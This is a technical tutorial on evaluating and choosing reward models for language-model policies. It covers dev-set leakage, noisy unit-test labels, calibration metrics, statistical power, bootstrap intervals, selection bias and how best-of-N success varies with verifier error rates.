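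This map has a Brier score of 0.09 on further candidates for the same tasks. On new tasks its expected Brier score is 0.41, because a reward-model score that went with an easy task is just as likely to go with a hard one. That is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, but a developer who split the data by candidate would see only the 0.09.

Related tasks should also go in the same group. Two bugs in the same code repository share much of their context, as do two questions about the same document. If the system will work on unfamiliar repositories, the developer should keep all the tasks from each repository together.

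Fitting a calibration map and choosing a reward model on the same tasks favours the most flexible map. For example, a useless reward model might be calibrated with a histogram map that has five candidates per bin, on tasks with a base rate of 50%. If outcomes are independent, its expected Brier score is 0.25 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.20 on the candidates used to fit the map and 0.25 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.30 on new ones. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the useless model appears to beat a constant prediction when it is worse.

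Reporting a reward model's success rate on the same tasks used to choose it inflates the result. Suppose ten reward models would each succeed on 70% of tasks in the long run, and a developer tests each on the same 100 tasks. If their errors are independent, the best one will succeed on about 77% of those tasks on average, through luck alone. In practice, reward models that score the same candidates share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller.

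Using test results to choose a different method for each benchmark is another form of this leak, and developers who did this for their own method would overstate its accuracy. *HSRM* (2026) deliberately gives this advantage to the simple scoring rules it competes with. In each of 16 combinations of dataset and policy, it compares its reward model with the rule that had the best test result. The reward model won 12 of these comparisons, tied two and lost two.

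### When the labels are wrong

Unit tests can pass a wrong patch because they check too little, or fail a correct one because they require details the task didn't specify. If these errors are random, they mostly shrink the measured differences between reward models. For example, if 10% of labels are flipped at random, reward models that pick a correct patch 90% and 80% of the time appear to succeed 82% and 74% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ranking stays the same.

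Systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose each of 100 tasks has one correct patch and one wrong patch, and on 30 of the tasks the tests pass the wrong patch and fail the correct one. Reward model C picks the correct patch 90% of the time on both kinds of task. Reward model T has learned the tests' quirks and picks the patch that passes 90% of the time:

| | Picks that pass the tests | Picks that are correct |
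|---|---|---|
| Reward model C | 63 + 3 = 66 | 63 + 27 = 90 |
| Reward model T | 63 + 27 = 90 | 63 + 3 = 66 |

The developer would choose T. This can happen when the dev labels come from the same kind of tests that labelled the training data, because both sets of labels have the same faults. Adding more tasks labelled the same way wouldn't help, so the developer needs some labels from another source, such as people reading the patches. Good tasks to start with are those where one finalist's pick passes the tests and the other's fails.

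Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved from SWE-RM's training data, because unfair tests or vague descriptions were usually the cause. On a dev set, that filter would also remove tasks that are just hard. If half of a policy's candidates succeed overall but none succeed on a fifth of the tasks, dropping those tasks raises the base rate from 50% to 62.5%, and a calibration map fitted to the remaining tasks will overestimate the chance of success.

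Partial credit is another way to limit the damage from an unfair test. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained policies on LeetCode programming problems using the share of tests passed instead of an all-or-nothing label. The problems have a median of 100 tests each, and some tests check edge cases that the problem leaves undefined, so a good program could pass 99% of the tests and still get a 0 under an all-or-nothing label. The share of tests passed is not a probability of success, though, since a program that fails 1% of its tests may have a serious bug.

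### A criterion for each use

| Use of the reward model | What to compare on the dev set |
|---|---|
| Picking one of N candidates | Success rate of the top-scored candidate, with the same N as in deployment |
| Stating a probability or setting a budget of attempts | Log loss or Brier score, after each model has its own map |
| Accepting or rejecting single candidates | Precision at a threshold, together with the share of successes accepted |

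*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that succeed. It's easy to reach a high precision by accepting very few candidates, so the developer should fix the required precision and see how many each reward model can accept. If two reward models both reach 95% precision, but one accepts 200 of 1,000 candidates and the other accepts 400, they deliver 190 and 380 successes. Each model needs its own acceptance threshold, and the developer should set it on different tasks from those used for the comparison.

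Comparing reward models at an arbitrary threshold can give confusing results. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests whether reward models can flag faulty translations of problems into formal statements, using a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty translations that are flagged. A process reward model had a precision of 0.562 and a recall of 0.158, while an outcome-trained model had a precision of 0.439 and a recall of 0.585. For every 100 faulty translations, the process model flags about 16 and raises about 12 false alarms, while the outcome model flags about 59 and raises about 75 false alarms. At this threshold, the outcome model is the better choice if missing a faulty translation is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The models' ECEs, 0.119 and 0.132, don't help with this choice.

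A threshold can also fail on new tasks. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds on GSM8K and applied them to other benchmarks. For the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, the threshold was supposed to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 64%, the model's overall error rate on GSM8K. With a trained probe as the scoring method, 75% of accepted answers were wrong on ARC-Challenge and 44% on StrategyQA. The model's overall error rates on those benchmarks were 77% and 47%, so accepted answers were only two or three points better than average. The limit held on StrategyQA mainly because the model's overall error rate was lower there than on GSM8K.

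Some systems use a reward model both to pick the best of N candidates and to state the pick's chance of success. The developer should then measure calibration on the picked candidates, as Kim and colleagues do with their best-of-N versions of ECE and the Brier score, because scores that are calibrated over all candidates can be miscalibrated on the picked ones. Suppose a policy produces five candidates for each of two tasks. On the easy task, four score 0.8 and succeed. On the hard task, one scores 0.8 and fails. The other five candidates score 0 and fail. The scores are perfectly calibrated over all ten candidates, since four of the five that score 0.8 succeed and none that score 0 do. But best-of-5 picks a candidate with a score of 0.8 on each task, and only one of the two picks succeeds.

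### When tasks are few

A developer with only 100 dev tasks may not want to set aside a third of them for fitting maps. *Cross-fitting* uses every task for both fitting and choosing. The developer divides the tasks into five groups of 20, fits a map on four groups and applies it to the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been held out once. Every task then has probabilities from a map fitted without it, so the developer can compare reward models on all 100. After choosing a reward model, the developer fits the final map on all 100 tasks.

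The groups must again consist of whole tasks. *Certified by Abstention* groups its data by problem when it computes AUC on GSM8K. The same idea works for choosing training settings. Kim and colleagues used cross-validation on their validation data to choose among six learning rates.

Cross-fitting doesn't remove the luck in picking the best of several reward models, so the winner still has to be tested on a separate set of tasks. If there aren't enough tasks for a test set, the developer can repeat the whole procedure five times, setting aside a different 20 tasks each time. In each round, the developer uses only the other 80 tasks to fit the maps and choose a reward model, then tests the chosen model on the 20. The average result estimates how well the procedure works, although different rounds may choose different reward models.

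### SWE-RM's training recipes

SWE-RM scores coding agents, which fix issues in real software over many steps. Shum and colleagues built it from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. SWE-RM takes the agent's full run and final patch as input, up to 256,000 tokens, and computes its score from the probabilities of YES and NO, as described earlier. They trained it on about 100,000 runs by three policies on tasks from about 170 repositories, and used unit tests to label the runs.

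To compare training recipes, Shum and colleagues had two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times. They computed AUC and ten-bin ECE over each policy's 16,000 runs, and best-of-32 success over the 500 tasks. They added AUC and ECE after two reward models with nearly equal best-of-N gains behaved very differently in reinforcement learning.

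One comparison kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed runs:

| Successes : failures | Best-of-32, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | ECE, Max | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | AUC, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 71.0% | 62.0% | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.805 |
| 1:1 | 70.2% | 60.8% | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.782 |
| 1:2 | 69.4% | 61.0% | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.789 |
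| 1:4 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 0.299 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| 1:8 | 70.6% | 60.2% | 0.541 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.778 |

For Max, the 1:4 ratio has the highest best-of-32 score, 71.8% against 71.0% for 2:1. That difference is only four of the 500 tasks, which could be due to chance, and on Flash 2:1 is ahead by two tasks. For Max, 2:1 also has a higher AUC and a much lower ECE, 0.121 against 0.299. On these figures, a developer who only wanted to pick among 32 runs by Max would choose 1:4, but Shum and colleagues wanted one reward model for several uses and chose 2:1.

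The gap in ECE may also exaggerate the difference between the recipes. Max solves 67% of tasks in a single attempt, which matches the share of successes in the 2:1 data. In the 1:4 data only 20% of runs succeed, so a model trained on it will tend to give Max scores that are too low. If the base rate were the only problem, the right correction would multiply the odds by

(0.67 / 0.33) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 8.1

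which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.89. A Platt map fitted on dev tasks would make this correction and could close much of the gap. The base rate can't explain everything, however. Flash solves 51.6% of tasks, closest to the 1:1 data, but 2:1 has the lower ECE there as well. To find out which recipe gives better probabilities, a developer would have to fit a map for each and compare Brier scores on other tasks.

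The comparison of data sources shows that choosing by ECE alone can select a poor reward model. For Flash, training only on SWE-smith gave the lowest ECE of seven mixtures, 0.033, but also the lowest best-of-32 success, 58.4%. Training only on SWE-rebench gave an ECE of 0.076 and tied for the highest success, 61.2%. Choosing by AUC can also miss the reward model with the highest success. For Max, training on combined runs from several policies gave a higher AUC than training only on Max's own runs, 0.751 against 0.727, but slightly lower best-of-32 success, 70.2% against 71.0%.

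The reward model's context limit had a larger effect than any of these choices. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which several earlier reward models share, it could score only 12.5% of runs, and best-of-32 success was 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every run, and success rose to 74.4%. A dev set without long runs would not have shown this difference.

The final model raised Flash's success rate from 51.6% for a single attempt to 62.0% with best-of-32, and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. These results use the same 500 tasks as the recipe comparisons, so they are probably somewhat too high. The five ratios differ by at most 2.4 points on Max, while the total gain is 7.6 points, so a lucky choice of ratio could account for only a small part of the gain. With OpenHands-LM-32B, a policy not used in the recipe comparisons, SWE-RM reached 48.8% with best-of-32, against 44.6% for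 the best competing reward model. This is some evidence that the gains carry over to other policies, but it comes from the same 500 tasks.

Shum and colleagues could have avoided the overlap without new labels by comparing recipes on 250 of the tasks and reporting results on the other 250, though both steps would have been noisier.

### Choosing on one half and reporting on the other

Matrenok and colleagues split their held-out data this way to choose among trained policies, and the same procedure works for reward models. For each of two chat datasets, they divided about 2,000 held-out prompts into a validation half and a test half. They also split their held-out programming problems, keeping the same mix of easy, medium and hard problems in both halves. For each combination of training algorithm, starting model and chat dataset, they trained 54 policies with different settings and saved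 each at five points. They chose one of these 270 checkpoints using the validation half and reported its results on the test half.

In one of these experiments, the policy that Matrenok and colleagues chose for their own algorithm had an average reward of 0.1948 on the validation half and 0.1972 on the test half. A chosen policy usually does worse on new data, but these test prompts drew higher rewards from the starting model too, which rose from 0.1493 to 0.1519. The chosen policy's lead over the starting model was 0.0455 on the validation half and 0.0453 on the test half, so picking the best of 270 checkpoints inflated the result very little. Each half had nearly 1,000 prompts, and they averaged rewards over three rounds of answers to each, so luck had less effect than it would with a small dev set.

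This split guards against choosing a policy that happened to suit the validation prompts. It can't reveal errors in the reward model, because the same reward model scored both halves. Matrenok and colleagues therefore also tested the chosen policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a different judge. They warn against using such benchmark results to choose the settings, since that would introduce selection bias into the reported results.

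### Can benchmark scores replace the comparison?

Reward models must be trained before they can be compared on a dev set, which takes a lot of compute when there are dozens of language models to start from. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) examined whether existing benchmark scores can predict the best starting point, or *base model*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs. For each base model, they chose the saved version of the reward model with the highest accuracy on validation data.

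Replacing a Llama 3 base model, the usual default, with the best base model of similar size improved the RewardBench result by 3% to 14%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the same benchmark was used to pick the best model and to measure its gain. However, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models consistently beat Llama 3 under two training methods, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

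Several of the 33 benchmarks they examined had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward-model performance. That sounds high enough to choose by, but a correlation over 40 models can come largely from separating weak models from strong ones, and a developer needs to identify the best few. Ahrabian and colleagues measured this with

overlap at k = (models in the top k on both the benchmark and RewardBench) / k

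If two of a benchmark's top five models are also among the five that make the best reward models, the overlap is 0.4. Even the best benchmarks had fairly low overlap near the top of the ranking.

A regression combined the number of parameters with four benchmarks, two for coding, one for safety and one for instruction following. For lists of the top five to ten models, the overlap was 18% higher on average than with the single most correlated benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the regression's settings by cross-validation, but they then fitted it to all 40 models and appear to have measured the overlap on those same models. The improvement could be smaller for new base models, so these predictions are better suited to making a shortlist than to choosing a single model.

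The shortlist should include reward models trained from earlier versions of the same model. On RewardBench, reward models trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while those trained from a version of Tülu 3 that had also learned from example answers scored 84.2. Starting from later versions of Tülu 3 gave lower scores, 81.6 when Tülu 3 had also been trained on preferences and 80.2 when it had then gone through a further stage of reinforcement learning.

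## How many dev tasks are enough to tell two reward models apart?

If the picks of two reward models differ in outcome on one task in ten, it takes about 1,950 tasks to detect a 2-point gap in success rate reliably. Most dev sets are much smaller. The calculation starts from the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks,

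SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

SWE-RM's best-of-32 success rate with Flash was 62% on 500 tasks, so its standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 58% to 66%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose reward model A succeeds on 62% of 500 tasks and reward model B on 60% of 500 other tasks. The standard error of the gap is √(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1 points, which is larger than the gap itself. If both models choose among the same candidates for the same tasks, a developer can do better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference in outcome on each task and computing the standard error from those differences. The difference is +1 if only A's pick succeeds, −1 if only B's does, and 0 if the outcomes match. If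 the outcomes differ on a share q of tasks and the gap is δ,

SE of the gap = √((q − δ²) / n)

For 500 tasks with q = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, the standard error is √(0.0996 / 500) = 0.014, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors. A alone is right on 30 tasks and B alone is right on 20. Fifty flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real gap. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms when there is no gap, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

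n = 2.80² × (q − δ²) / δ² = 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950

With 500 tasks, the power is only 29%. The number of tasks depends heavily on both the gap and how often the outcomes differ:

| Share of tasks with different outcomes | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the variance of the per-task difference between two language models is close to p(1 − p) on many benchmarks, where p is the success rate. At a 62% success rate, the two models would have different outcomes on about 24% of tasks, and detecting a 2-point gap would take about 4,600 tasks. Two reward models that choose from the same candidates should differ less often, because they can differ only on tasks where some candidates succeed and others fail. A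 developer can run a small pilot to estimate q, the share of tasks on which the two reward models' outcomes differ.

Published success rates alone aren't enough to calculate q, the fraction of tasks on which the two reward models lead to different outcomes. With OpenHands-LM-32B as the policy, SWE-RM's 4.2-point lead over the best competing reward model is 3.0 standard errors if q is 10%, but only 1.9 if q is 24%.

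Choosing a model requires less evidence than proving that it's better. In the example with q = 0.10 and a true gap of 2 points, picking the higher scorer selects the better model about 92% of the time with 500 tasks, and about 74% of the time with 100 tasks if a coin flip settles ties. If the two models cost the same to run, the developer should take the one with the higher dev score, even when the gap isn't statistically significant.

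### Why 16,000 runs are not 16,000 observations

Shum and colleagues computed AUC and ECE over 32 runs of each of 500 tasks. Runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional run provides less information than a run at a new task. For m runs per task,

effective number of observations = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs at the same task. If ρ = 0.5, the 16,000 runs are worth 16,000 / 16.5, or about 970 independent runs. Flash succeeds on 51.6% of single attempts, and the standard error of that figure is then 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 if all the runs were independent. Four runs per task would be worth 800 independent runs, and no number of runs per task could be worth more than 1,000. The effective number differs for AUC and ECE, which also depend on the scores, but adding tasks will usually help more than adding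 runs per task.

The effect can be large on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the simple formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of the success rate was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten versions from each of ten templates. The formula underestimated this increase by 13% to 21%, mainly because it doesn't account for templates being drawn from a small pool without replacement.

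Tasks can also share a source. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, and Qiu found a median correlation of 0.034 between outcomes in the same repository. Even this small correlation matters because a repository has 42 tasks on average. By the formula, the 500 tasks are equivalent to about 210 independent ones for predicting success on unfamiliar repositories, and fewer still because the repositories differ greatly in size. A comparison of two reward models is probably less affected, because the correlation fell to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, which affects both models.

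### What more candidates can do

A best-of-8 result also depends on which eight candidates the policy happened to produce. Averaging each task's result over K fresh sets of candidates reduces this source of noise:

variance of the gap = (variance between tasks + variance between candidate sets / K) / n

Wang found that on MATH500, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers. Wang compared pairs of language models, and the ratio may differ for reward models. If the ratio were exactly one half, the variance between candidate sets would be four times the variance between tasks. Using four sets per task would then reduce the number of tasks needed from 1,950 to about 780, but more sets could never reduce it below 390.

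Shum and colleagues average their results for fewer than 32 candidates over five random draws and report the variance. This variance reflects which candidates were drawn but not which tasks were chosen, an omission that Wang criticizes as common in error bars. The draws also come from the same 32 runs, so they overlap and provide less information than sets of new runs would.

### The bootstrap over tasks

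There is no simple standard-error formula for the gap in AUC between two reward models that score several candidates per task. The *bootstrap* estimates it by resampling the dev set:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the n dev tasks, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all of a task's candidates, labels and scores together.
2. Compute the metric for both reward models on this sample and record the difference.
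3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences as a 95% interval.

For example, five tasks with outcome differences of +1, 0, 0, −1 and +1 have an average gap of 0.2. If a draw contains tasks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, its gap is (1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The spread of these gaps over many draws estimates how much the gap would vary between dev sets.

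Resampling single candidates would treat the 32 runs on a task as independent and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions because its data include several paraphrases of each. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

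If the developer cross-fits calibration maps, they must refit the maps on each bootstrap resample and keep all copies of a repeated task in the same group. For a plain success rate, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the formula gives the same answer. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired, clustered and bootstrap comparisons for language-model evaluations.

The bootstrap can't make up for having too few repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories and resampled whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 53% of the time. With a single repository, the intervals never contained it, because every resample was identical.

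Intervals based on the normal distribution are also usually far too narrow on small benchmarks, as *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows. The paper advises against using them below a few hundred data points. If all 20 candidates above an acceptance threshold succeed, the standard-error formula gives zero, and so does the bootstrap, since every resample contains only successes. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on the failure rate.

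### Why small samples inflate ECE

Sampling error can raise or lower a measured success rate, but it tends to raise ECE, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. Take a perfectly calibrated model with 500 independent candidates whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten bins, each bin has 50 candidates. The success rate in a bin still differs from the mean score by chance, and the average size of that difference is about

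0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / 50)

For a perfectly calibrated reward model, the expected absolute gap between predicted probability and observed frequency is 0.056 in the middle of the scale and about 0.024 in the end bins. Averaging over all ten bins gives an expected ECE of 0.045. Using twenty bins would raise this to 0.063. Reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins would take about 10,000 independent candidates.

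*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the inflation in ECE grows as the true calibration error shrinks. In a middle bin with 50 candidates, the measured gap averages 0.056 when the true gap is zero and 0.105 when it is 0.10. ECE therefore makes a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one look more alike than they are.

Dependence between runs adds to the problem. With 16,000 independent, evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 0.008. If the runs were equivalent to only 970 independent ones, it would be about 0.03. In Shum and colleagues' comparison of seven data mixtures, four had ECEs between 0.033 and 0.039 for Max, so the order of those four may mean little.

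### Correcting the estimate

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a correction that meteorologists had developed for the squared calibration error. It subtracts the part of each bin's squared gap that chance alone would produce. For a bin with m candidates, mean score s and success rate y, the corrected term is

(s − y)² − y(1 − y) / (m − 1)

If 50 candidates in a bin have a mean score of 0.70 and a success rate of 0.60, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.24 / 49 = 0.0049, which leaves 0.0051. The developer then averages these terms, weighting each bin by its share of candidates. The developer should keep any negative terms, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. Kumar and colleagues prove that with the correction, the number of labels needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number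 of bins. Without the correction, it grows in proportion to the number of bins.

ECE itself has no such formula. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new success rates around the observed ones, measure how much the simulated ECE exceeds the original on average, and subtract that excess. This correction made the estimates more accurate on two image-classification datasets, but they present it as a heuristic without a guarantee. For the calibrated model above, the correction would only reduce the expected ECE from 0.045 to about 0.026. The simulation adds noise to rates that already contain noise, so it underestimates the bias when the true gap is zero.

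Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose half the candidates in a bin score 0.61 and succeed 71% of the time, while the other half score 0.69 and succeed 59% of the time. Both the mean score and the success rate are 0.65, so the bin shows no gap even though every score is off by 0.10. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a Platt-scaled image classifier tested on 25,000 images. They measured a calibration error of around 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that the true error was at least twice that.

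Using more bins reveals more of these hidden errors but leaves fewer candidates in each bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimizes their upper bound on the total bias. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of candidates give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. One method uses as many such bins as possible while the success rate still rises from bin to bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that this method works well for uncalibrated models but doesn't select the number of bins well for perfectly calibrated ones, for which four or fewer is best. A developer comparing two reward models can avoid much of this problem by using the difference in Brier score, which needs no bins, and using ECE only to describe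 the winner.

### How much the winner's score is inflated

Suppose ten reward models would all succeed on 62% of tasks in the long run. On 500 dev tasks, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.17 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest dev score is too high by an average of 1.54 × 2.17 = 3.3 points.

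The inflation is smaller when the models share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, only the part they don't share affects which one wins:

inflation = 1.54 × SE × √(1 − r)

For r = 0.8, this gives 1.5 points. With that correlation and a 62% success rate, any two models have different outcomes on about 9% of tasks, close to the 10% in the earlier example.

| Equally good models compared | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.8 |
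|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |

If one model is much better than the rest, it will usually get the top score because it is better, and its score will be less inflated. In the example, all ten models are equally good, so choosing any of them loses no quality.

Testing many models also produces more false alarms. If a developer compares nine new models with the current one and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, a simple correction is to divide the 5% by nine, which raises the required gap from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors. Detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power then takes about 3,250 tasks instead of 1,950.

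### Using the same dev set again and again

These inflation figures assume that the developer fixed the list of models in advance. In practice, developers look at dev results, change the training data or the prompt, and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much this can inflate held-out accuracy. They created 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label that was a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and at least a minimum size in both sets, then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set.

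Picking the best of 500 unrelated, useless classifiers would have inflated the score by only about 1.5 points on a held-out set of that size. The vote inflated it far more because it combined hundreds of small chance gains. A developer who keeps every change that slightly raises a reward model's dev score can accumulate chance gains in the same way.

*Nested cross-validation* is the earlier procedure of repeating all the fitting and choosing with different tasks set aside each time. It accounts only for decisions that the developer repeats in every round. If the developer sees the final average, thinks of a better prompt and runs everything again, the set-aside tasks have influenced the design.

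Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. Applied to reward models, it would divide the labelled tasks into an open part, which the developer can study freely, and a locked part, which only the algorithm can read. For each question, such as a reward model's success rate, the algorithm compares the answers on the two parts. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the answer from the open part. Otherwise, it returns the locked answer plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The developer learns very little about the locked tasks, so has little opportunity to overfit to them.

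In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but with a threshold of 0.04 its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, which is too imprecise for choosing between reward models 2 points apart. The formal guarantee also requires about 55 million locked tasks, by the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof, for 100 questions, a budget of ten and a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. They used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use.

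A fresh test set is simpler and removes the inflation entirely, however the developer used the dev set. It requires new labels, and its result still has sampling error. For a 62% success rate, the standard error is 2.2 points on 500 tasks and 4.9 points on 100. If the developer changes the reward model because of a disappointing test result, the test tasks become dev tasks, and an unbiased estimate for the new version requires another set.

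## Does the dev-set winner stay reliable when it picks from many candidates?

A reward model that won a dev comparison with eight candidates per task can still be a poor choice for picking from 64. The winning score tends to rise with the number of candidates, N, so success at large N depends on the candidates with the very highest scores. If every task has the same score distribution, half of all best-of-N picks come from the top 1 − 0.5^(1/N) of that distribution, which is the top 8.3% for N = 8 and the top 1.1% for N = 64. A dev set of 200 tasks with eight candidates each has 1,600 candidates, but only about 17 are in the top 1.1%. A success rate based on 17 candidates can have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

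### A verifier that accepts or rejects

The effect of N is easiest to calculate for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, such as a test suite. Suppose the system submits a random accepted candidate and fails if the verifier accepts none. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. For one candidate,

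a = P(correct and accepted) = TPR × p

s = P(accepted) = a + FPR × (1 − p)

An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. If candidates are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The number it accepts makes no difference to the chance that a random one of them is correct, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(success) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

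Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to candidates from several policies. With p = 0.1, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a is 0.09 and s is 0.18:

| N | This verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 43% | 65% |
| 32 | 50% | 97% |
| No limit | 50% | 100% |

With more candidates, the verifier is more likely to accept at least one, but half of what it accepts is wrong, so the success rate can't exceed 50%. False acceptances affect this ceiling more than rejections of correct candidates do. Halving the FPR to 0.05 would raise it to 67%, while raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 would raise it only to 53%.

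When N is small, false acceptances can be hard to notice. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N × FPR, which is one percentage point for N = 10 and an FPR of 0.001. But if the policy solves a hard task only once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier with the same FPR and a TPR of 0.9 still limits the success rate on that task to 47%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so a developer should calculate it for each task and then average the results. Suppose p is 0.2 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. Putting the average, 0.1, into the formula gives a ceiling of 50%, but the true ceiling is 69% on the first half and 0 on the second, or 35% overall. Averaging first also inflates forecasts of *coverage*, the chance that at least one candidate is correct. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition maths problems 27% of the time on average, which would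 give 96% coverage with ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### When the policy improves or the judges multiply

A stronger policy solves more tasks, but its wrong answers can also be harder to catch. Iyengar measured how often the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, passed programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected. This false positive rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it closely tracked ability across 17 models.

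If a verifier outputs scores, resetting its threshold for each policy is a partial remedy. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each policy's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A developer who upgrades the policy therefore needs to reset the threshold using the new policy's candidates.

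A majority vote among several judges can raise or lower the ceiling, which depends on the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate. The vote lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Replacing one call to a random judge with a vote over nine calls raised false acceptances by 5% and true acceptances by 3%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

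### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N replaces the average precision of accepted candidates with the precision at the very top of the score range. To calculate its success rate on one task, divide the scores into ordered bins. Let R_b be the share of candidates in bin b or lower, and p_b the success rate in bin b. The highest of N scores falls in bin b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N, so with random tie-breaking inside a bin

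P(success) = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · p_b

As N grows, the top bin's share of the picks approaches 1, and the success rate approaches that bin's success rate.

Suppose reward models D and E score the same candidates, 38% of which are correct, and every task has the same distribution of scores:

| | Share of candidates | Success rate, D | Success rate, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 50% | 12% | 10% |
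| Middle scores | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| Top scores | 2% | 40% | 90% |

D gives its highest scores to a few candidates that look excellent and are usually wrong. The AUCs are similar, 0.77 for D and 0.80 for E, because only 2% of candidates are in the top bin. Best-of-N results are much further apart:

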